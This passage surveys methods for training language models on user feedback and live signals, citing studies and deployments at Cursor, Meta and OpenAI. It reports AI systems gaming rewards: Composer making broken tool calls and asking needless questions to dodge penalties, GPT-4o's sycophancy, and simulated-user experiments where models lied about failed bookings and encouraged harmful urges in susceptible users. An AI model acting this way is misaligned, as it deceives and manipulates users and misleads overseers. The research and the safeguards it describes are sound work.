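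Users also leave many complaints unspoken. In *ThoughtTrace*, 1,058 recruited participants chatted with AI models and privately noted their reactions. The notes contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages revealed only 450. Leading models were poor at guessing the private reactions, even when they could see the user's next message. Their guesses averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 (no overlap with the user's note) to 5. Having to write notes may have made people more critical, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary use.

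Politeness causes the opposite error, making a failed attempt look like a success. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models each night on the attempts that a separate classifier had accepted as successes. The classifier received the simulated user's request and reaction but not the attempt. An early version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored silence and wordless departures.

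Even that version failed on customer-service tasks, where the customers saw the conversation but not the company's database. It classified their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. A better classifier of reactions wouldn't have helped, because the customers didn't know the tasks had failed.

### Training on a verdict about one response

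A thumbs-up on a single response depends not only on its quality but also on how hard the question was and how generous the user is. One user may approve of a mediocre answer to an easy question, while another rejects the best available answer to a hard one. When an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt, they judge both by the same standards, so these influences cancel out of the difference between the responses' rewards.

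*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people rank answers from two anonymous models. Those rankings are ordinary labels, but people visit the site largely to test models, and their prompts include more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than those in WildChat.

To train on separate good and bad verdicts, a developer can use an unpaired objective such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). It keeps DPO's implied reward, g = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), but compares it with a baseline z instead of a second response's reward. The baseline is β times an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. Leaving out weights, the loss is

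- 1 − sigmoid(g − z) for a response marked good;
- 1 − sigmoid(z − g) for a response marked bad.

Training therefore raises the probability of a good response by more than the policy's general drift, and does the reverse for a bad one. The developer can use the weights to compensate when one kind of verdict is much rarer than the other, as praise is in WildChat.

Liu, Zhang and Choi tried KTO on positive and negative feedback from WildChat. Mistral-7B improved from 3.1 to 5.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. Vicuna-7B barely changed on MT-Bench and fell from 26.0 to 24.3 on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder.

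Another option is to train a reward model on single verdicts and use it to produce the comparisons. *WildReward* (2026) did this with users' feedback, without any human-labelled pairs. On standard benchmarks, its models, with four and eight billion parameters, matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion. They did particularly well on tests of correctness, perhaps because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong.

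### Turning a complaint into a comparison

A follow-up message can also help produce the missing second response. Jin and colleagues give the model a user's complaint, such as "i said 2000 + word" from someone who had asked for a 2,000-word essay, and have it revise its response. They then train the policy on the pair with DPO, using the revision as the winner and the original as the loser.

This relies on an assumption that *UPSHIFT* (2026) writes out. Let R be the user's satisfaction with a response to the original request x, yₜ₋₁ the response that the user criticized and yₜ the next one. Then

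average of R(yₜ, x) − R(yₜ₋₁, x) > 0,

taken over messages that contain feedback. The inequality can hold even if many individual revisions are worse. The model may misunderstand the complaint, the message may move the task forward instead of correcting it, or the user may have changed goals. DPO nevertheless treats every revision as a win.

Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's responses in the conversations with Llama's, because they were training Llama-3.1-8B and didn't want to train it on GPT's text. They kept the users' messages, so a user's complaint could refer to a fault that the new response didn't have.

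They compared revisions written with the feedback against new responses written without seeing the feedback or the original response. On WildChat conversations held back for testing, an AI judge preferred the Llama model's answers to ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time before this training. That rose to 46.3% after training on responses written without the feedback, and to 52.0% after training on revisions written with it. Training without the feedback text therefore produced about 70% of the improvement, although users' complaints had still determined which responses to replace. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses single prompts, the two methods were nearly equal, at 34.7% and 35.2%.

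People confirmed part of this result. Ten participants each judged 50 responses and preferred the model trained on revisions over the original Llama model 72.6% of the time. They didn't compare it with the version trained without the feedback.

### Seven filters for WildChat

Jin and colleagues filtered the data heavily before training. Their rules amount to seven steps:

1. Keep conversations in English.
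2. Remove those built on a widely copied instruction for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.
3. Keep users with between 3 and 100 conversations. Fewer give little sense of what a user wants, and more often indicate an automated account.
4. Remove conversations with more than 10 turns, which tend to lose focus.
5. Use a language model to find users who give meaningful feedback, then the messages that contain it.
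6. Discard a revision if a reward model scores it below the original response.
7. Discard a pair if the original is too short, has a reward below −1, or scores more than 1 point below the revision.

Steps 1 to 4 need only counts, language tags and text matching, so it makes sense to run them before paying for model calls. But these steps also discard useful data. Feedback makes up 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn, so removing long conversations loses some of the messages most likely to contain it. Keeping only English conversations means complaints in other languages never affect the model.

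Step 5 is error-prone. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations by hand and had GPT-4o-mini do the same. Only 61% of the messages the model flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages that did. Missing feedback matters less than flagging feedback that isn't there, because a large product has plenty of conversations. In 97 of Kongsilp's simulated shopping runs, final performance tended to be worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (rank correlation −0.81).

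The upper limit on the reward gap in step 7 is surprising, because Melikidze and colleagues got their best policies from pairs with large gaps. Jin and colleagues argue that a large gap often means the prompt was ambiguous and the two responses interpreted it differently. The two studies used different reward scales and sources of responses, so each rule could be right for its own data.

Training on revisions gained 23.4 percentage points in the tests on users' conversations and 17.7 on standard benchmarks with the quality filters in steps 6 and 7, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without them. However, the filters also discard pairs where the reward model's scores conflict with what the user wanted. If someone asks for a blunter answer and the reward model scores the polite one higher, the pair is removed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the reward model's scoring rather than users'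 preferences.

A dataset drawn from 1,268 people trained a better policy than one of the same size drawn from 10. A developer who ranks conversations only by how much feedback they contain could end up with conversations from only a few talkative users.

### Consent and personal data

Paid annotators know that their judgements will train a model, but someone asking a chatbot for help with a letter to a doctor may not know that their feedback will too. Researchers who collect conversations usually tell users what they are agreeing to. *WildChat* offered users free access to GPT models in return for their conversation logs. Participants in *ThoughtTrace* gave informed consent, with a promise of anonymity and the right to withdraw, and an ethics board approved the study.

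In a commercial product, permission to train on a conversation depends on the terms of service and the user's settings, both of which can change. The safest practice is to store the permission with each conversation and check it before applying any other filter. A thumbs-up is not consent to train on the conversation above it, because the user may only have meant to rate one answer, and the conversation may also contain a colleague's email or a child's school report.

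Removing personal data takes more care than deleting names:

- It should happen before anyone sends conversations to annotators or to another company's model for classification.
- Consistent placeholders preserve more meaning than blanks. "You mixed up Person 1 and Person 2" still works as feedback, while the same sentence with both names deleted doesn't.
- Revisions need a second check, because the model may copy details from the complaint into its new response.
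- Summaries of a user's preferences are personal data as well. Jin and colleagues build one for each user from past conversations and include it in the training prompt.

Even thorough removal of personal information can miss people whose circumstances identify them. Liu, Zhang and Choi warn that models trained on dialogues may leak private information, and ask others to use their method only for research.

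Withdrawing a conversation is harder after training, because deleting it from the dataset doesn't remove its effect from the policy. A team that retrains from the original model each round can leave the conversation out next time, if it has recorded which training examples came from which user. Leaving it out is harder with online collection. Training on the user's own device, the setting that Kongsilp studies, keeps the conversations there, but each model then learns from only one person's feedback.

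### How a follow-up changes each token's probability

A revision may alter parts of a response that the user never complained about. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, keep the original response and look at how the follow-up changes the model's own probabilities. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), works like this:

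1. Take the conversation so far, x, the response, y, and the user's next message, o.
2. Calculate the probability of each token in the response, given x and the preceding tokens.
3. Add o to the prompt as a hint and recalculate the probabilities of the same tokens.
4. Give the token at position i, written yᵢ, the score

   Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎)],

   where y₍<i₎ means the tokens before it.
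5. Update the policy without the hint, making tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma had a probability of 0.6 before the hint and 0.05 after it. The comma's score is then log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5. If the probability of YES rises from 0.7 to 0.8, its score is about +0.13. Training then makes the model less likely to continue after YES while keeping the correct answer, whereas a thumbs-down on the whole response couldn't have separated the correct answer from the unwanted continuation.

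On average, this update moves the policy towards the predictions it makes with the hint, which is why the researchers call it self-distillation. It needs no reward model or new responses. The researchers prove that the method increases the user's hidden reward, but only if users choose messages with probability proportional to e^reward and the model interprets them by Bayes' rule. They describe both assumptions as idealized.

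An irrelevant message should do little harm. When the user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the scores were close to zero throughout. A mistaken complaint is more dangerous. If a user insists that a correct date is wrong and the model treats the complaint as correct, the date gets a negative score.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a curated 3% of WildChat that favours conversations with signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes. They repeated the experiment with 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

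| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, curated | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, curated | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 |

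Curated conversations improved the larger model on every test. Random ones helped less and slightly lowered its score on hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. The smaller model gained most on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts. The researchers think the method works best when a model can interpret the follow-up reliably. Many of the changes are only about a point and could easily be noise.

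Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged responses, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written, cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the gains didn't come from imitating those responses. Training with the follow-ups shuffled between conversations would test more directly how much the model learns from what users write.

### Corrections, preferences and new requests

One message can contain several kinds of feedback. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split each message into parts and check each part against the original request. A part is a fix if every fully acceptable response would need the change, and a refinement if the change is compatible with the request but optional. Any other part gives no information about the original request. In their example, a factual correction and a reminder of a length limit are fixes, a request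 for a kitchen analogy is a refinement, and a request for an unrelated poem is neither.

Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts of real users' feedback as fixes, 43% as refinements, and 38% as offering nothing reliable to learn. Training a model to satisfy every request by default would therefore give many people features that someone else wanted.

Li and colleagues train two small sets of added weights. One learns the fixes through a version of SDPO, with a penalty for changing behaviour that the feedback didn't concern. The other determines from a new prompt and the draft response whether a refinement is needed. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, their method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while SDPO on whole messages raised it to 49.6. With Ministral3-14B, their method raised the score from 49.8 to 53.2, while SDPO lowered it to 48.7.

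Feedback is easier to read from simulated users' conversations than from real ones. An AI model judged feedback to be relevant, specific and actionable, and to identify a real problem, in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Matching the types of task hardly narrowed the gap. Training Ministral on real feedback raised its win rate on other real users' queries by only about one percentage point.

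### The dispute over noise

Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether the content of a complaint helps, beyond showing that a response failed. They took 20,000 conversations with negative feedback from each of their two sources. GPT-4o-mini answered the original prompts again, either with the feedback in view or from scratch, and the researchers fine-tuned two older models on its answers. These are the WildChat results:

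| Training responses | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Written from scratch | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the feedback | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Seeing the feedback helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones. Results were similar with the Chatbot Arena conversations, except that one of the two models didn't improve on the short questions either. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench's prompts state clearly what the user wants, and that training a model to guess unstated wishes makes it follow stated ones less closely.

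They also found that prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. In Chatbot Arena, many of these prompts were jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety training. Rewarding every praised response would therefore reward some of the worst ones. A team can screen praised responses for safety first, or use only negative feedback, as Liu, Zhang and Choi did in their main experiments. In WildChat, by contrast, the prompts that earned praise were higher in quality than average.

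Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful but that AI judges fail to detect its value. They first planted errors in good responses, for example by reversing cause and effect, and had a model revise each response with or without simulated feedback. Feedback that explained the correction raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 49% to 81% for Qwen3-8B. Feedback that said only "Wrong" raised it by about 3 and 10 percentage points respectively, which suggests that a thumbs-down has some value too.

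They then took 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations. Gemini's revisions resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while Qwen's did so in 53% and 26%. Yet for both models, a stronger Gemini model acting as judge preferred the revisions written without feedback. When only the revision with feedback had resolved the issue, the judge picked it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Other tests suggested that judges favour stylistic polish and have more trouble recognizing a correction they couldn't have made themselves.

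The results on real conversations are less reliable than those on planted errors. Another AI model judged whether each revision had resolved the issue, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real feedback, on 63 cases. The researchers call the real-data measure an approximation. This measure also favours revisions written with the feedback, because it checks whether a response satisfies a request that the other version's writer never saw.

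The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues improved individual responses and didn't train a model on them. They also used an AI model to select feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and kept only that 47.9% of the total. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's decisions. Liu, Zhang and Choi didn't filter feedback this way. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions being vegan, a vegan recipe is the right revision for that user, but using it as training data for the original prompt teaches the model to leave out meat and cheese for everyone.

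Biased judges could still explain part of the mixed training results. When Liu, Zhang and Choi compared responses to Chatbot Arena prompts, a reward model preferred the version written with feedback only 19% of the time when given just the original prompt, but 48% when also given the feedback. However, GPT-4 judged both of their benchmarks with the same instructions, so a bias against responses written with feedback would have to vary, perhaps growing with difficulty, to produce gains on one benchmark and losses on the other.

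Human judges could help settle this, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that people struggled to compare such long responses on so many subjects. An easier test would be to train on feedback that applies to everyone, give the new policy fresh prompts of the kind that drew complaints, and ask people only whether the same fault recurs. Until there are results from such a test, using complaints to find conversations worth sending to annotators is probably safer than using them as labels.

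## Training on live user signals, and how models game them

Some companies turn users' reactions into rewards without using annotators. Software records what users do after seeing the current model's responses and converts it into rewards, and training on those rewards produces the next model they use. Training moves the model towards responses that are rewarded more than they deserve, so the next batch of data contains more of them. An archive of old conversations can also contain misleading feedback, but the share of it stays fixed.

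### Who responds, what they reward and what the code counts

Most users never react, and those who do aren't typical. Suppose 10,000 people receive an answer that helps 7,000 of them. If 1% of the people it helped click thumbs-up and 5% of the other 3,000 click thumbs-down, the company records 70 approvals and 150 complaints, an approval rate of 32%. Then 1,000 of the dissatisfied users give up on the product. The next batch has 70 approvals and 100 complaints, and the approval rate rises to 41% although the answers are no better. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) similarly describes some people who, after noticing that a chatbot flattered them, stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks.

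Users who do vote may approve of responses that do them no good, because they can't vote against a harm they haven't noticed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for responses that could distort a user's beliefs or take over decisions that depend on the user's own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only where users had already acted on the model's judgement or sent messages it wrote, often because they regretted doing so. The ratings covered whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

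The logging code can also misrecord a sensible reaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that learns from whether programmers accept code suggestions. If a programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, the system records a rejection, even if they accept the suggestion after spending 12 seconds reading it because it was long and correct. This favours suggestions that people can read quickly, and collecting votes from more people doesn't correct the bias.

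### Cursor's autocomplete

Cursor makes a code editor, and its first live loop trained Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

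0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

The training method needs suggestions from the current model, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects the next batch of data from it. Each round of release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers working at the same pace as before would have accepted roughly as many suggestions, with fewer bad ones to ignore.

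### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, a larger model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Data pipelines turn billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
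3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting data from it.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day and the data stays on-policy or nearly so. The signal is still noisy, and training needs large batches.

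The main argument for training on live user signals is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*: models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment, and then try tricks that earn rewards there.

In a live test with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are small for a single test, but they could add up for a team that releases several versions a day. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to the signals the model trains on, so they are weak evidence of benefits beyond those signals.

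Persistence in particular can rise even when the model becomes less useful. Suppose a model makes 80 easy edits and 20 risky ones, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones. Overall, 82% of its edits persist. If the model stops attempting the risky edits, the figure rises to 90%, but users get less done. Something like this happened to Composer during training.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

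Composer sometimes calls a tool, such as a file reader, with a malformed request. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

To see why training rewarded this, suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model would succeed at a certain task one time in five. A valid call then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call, which is discarded, in effect earns 0. Training makes the valid calls that failed less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other actions, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, so that each earns −1, less than the −0.6 average for a valid call on this task.

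An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a task, so one mistake barely affects the reward at the end. In May 2026, Cursor described a more precise correction for a later version of Composer. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to bring its probabilities without the hint closer to those it gives with the hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues did much the same with users' follow-up messages.

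The other hack was harder to define as a mistake, because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Because of a quirk in the reward function, asking more questions never stopped being advantageous, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, though it hasn't published the formula.

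Tab can also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which earns a reward of 0. This is intended, since a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But when a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug and it makes no edit, the bug remains.

### Love reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant on a single signal, the Love reaction, which is a heart emoji users can choose by pressing on a message. Users give one to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers built a dataset of a million responses, raised the share with Love reactions to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get one.

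They chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearted responses on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This could simply mean that people who like the product give more hearts and also keep using it.

To test whether the reward model could predict live results, Meta used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had measured in live tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. However, Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to raise the score. A score that predicts well in that case can become less reliable once a policy is trained to raise it, as happened in the retraining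 rounds that Wolf and colleagues simulated.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on Love. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
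| Live Love reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The three versions received about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 Love reactions per million prompts. The moderate version's gain therefore comes from about 97 extra Love reactions, and its confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

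Only the gap between Bradley-Terry scores is meaningful, so the 4% and 16% losses of helpfulness that Han and colleagues describe are not meaningful as percentages. A gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's response to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

The aggressive version also began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. In one example, a user typed gibberish and the assistant kept wishing them a fantastic day. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to receive a heart as the average message. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

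But farewells can't account for most of the 28%. If they attract twice the usual number of hearts, having them in an extra 2% of messages would raise the total by only about 2%. The more visible change was a cheerful, enthusiastic tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People may want that tone in those conversations, but the extra hearts aren't evidence of better answers, because the Love model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. It also tended to penalise appropriate refusals, since people rarely send a heart in response to one. Filtering the training data for this hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward.

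### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's researchers found the goodbyes in an experiment, but OpenAI released its mistake to the public in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

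New reward signals that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an honest one, and each of three new signals raises the flattering answer's score by 0.125. The honest answer still scores higher with any one or two of the new signals, so a team that tests each signal separately would approve all three. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.075 higher.

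OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report. They write that users in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that the version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people. Afterwards, OpenAI's staff concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

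The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The late-March version it restored had some of the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. But the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those improvements.

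### Do real users expose a hack?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. In production, users are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a "bug report". Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model.

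The argument depends mostly on that condition, and Cursor's own examples show how it can fail. Composer earned reward by asking needless questions, and Cursor discovered this by monitoring the share of responses with edits, which wasn't part of the reward. Users may well have been annoyed, but their annoyance didn't affect the reward in a way that stopped the behaviour.

GPT-4o's fault was flattery, and users in the test liked it. Votes and daily return both favoured the flattering version, so collecting more of either would have made OpenAI more confident in it. Users did expose the problem within days of the full release, which is a point in Cursor's favour, but they did so by complaining in public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these critics as OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not resemble the people in the test. One of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good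 business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential, an answer that someone seriously proposing the café might have given a thumbs-up.

Cursor's argument is therefore strongest where users soon find out whether a response worked. If code doesn't run, the user complains within minutes. A bad business plan can take a year to fail, and a user may never learn that a belief the chatbot confirmed is false. Programming also has slow failures. For example, an edit with a security hole can stay in the codebase for years and count as a success throughout.

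### Manipulating the susceptible few

Researchers had warned of this before the GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist for users who described urges such as drug use or violence, and it learned to encourage those urges.

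The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, with background notes suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Overall approval would hardly change as a result. If approval among the 2% rose from 50% to 100%, the average would rise by one percentage point.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

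All the users in this study were language models, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. The votes that Sharma and colleagues analysed suggest that real users create some of the same incentive. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user's votes can change a feedback-trained model for everyone.

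Other recent work suggests that the link between human preferences and sycophancy is weaker, or at least depends more on whose preferences are used. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to elicit disempowering ones. This hardly changed the share of disempowering responses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of human preferences. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating response by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, favoured the less validating response by 2.3 points. Across all kinds of claims,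 the two groups favoured validation by only 8.6 and 1.5 points respectively.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Removing user votes from the reward therefore won't make a model candid if its earlier training data was full of flattery. But these models learned from fixed preference datasets, one of them labeled by GPT-4o, so we can't infer much from the study about how much sycophancy a live thumbs-up reward adds.

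### Safeguards for a live loop

A separate reward for quality should come from people or tests that can catch problems users miss, and it has to apply to the same responses that users' signals are rewarding. Meta had separate helpfulness and safety rewards but applied each only to its own set of prompts, so on the Love prompts neither lowered a response's score for a needless goodbye. For future work, Han and colleagues at Meta suggest rewarding Love only when a response's helpfulness score is high. Their training method generates four responses and learns from the best. With this rule, it would first drop any response below a helpfulness threshold and then pick the one with the highest Love score.

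Developers can also wait for a more meaningful outcome than the user's first reaction. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple code suggestions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters programmers keep. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

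However, measuring an outcome later doesn't ensure that it reflects benefit to the user. Daily return is a delayed outcome, and it favoured the sycophantic model. It also remained a goal at OpenAI, where an October 2025 memo called for 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Measures closer to the user's task, such as whether a customer had to contact support again about the same problem, are safer, but they also arrive late. If Cursor waited a week to see whether an edit survived, the model that wrote it could be more than 30 versions old. Jackson and colleagues expect this tension to ease somewhat as agents take on longer jobs, because users will respond less often but will judge finished work.

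Randomly assigning users to model versions helps distinguish improvements in the model from changes in who is using it. Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, tested live updating this way in *AIGQ* (2026). Over ten days, its search suggestions drew more clicks with daily model updates than without them. Because clicks were also the reward, this shows only that daily updates helped the model get clicks. A separate 30-day test of the whole system found 10% more orders, which is better evidence that shoppers found what they wanted.

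Randomness within a model's choices is useful too, if the system records how likely each choice was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes production systems that log this probability and correct for it during learning. Suppose a model gave short answers 20% of the time, and users approved of 30% of its short answers and 20% of its long ones, for an overall approval rate of 22%. To estimate the approval rate of a new model that would give short answers 60% of the time, the system counts each logged reaction to a short answer three times (60/20) and each reaction to a long one half (40/80), which gives 26%. The correction can't help with kinds of answers the old model never gave. It also doesn't fix the bias in who responds. Even with users assigned at random, Meta got a heart on only one message in a thousand.

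The last safeguard is a release gate, a test that can stop a new version even if users seem to like it. *AgentX* (2026), which describes a recommender system that runs its own experiments, lets guardrail metrics block a change because a change can raise the main score while making the product worse over time. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy.

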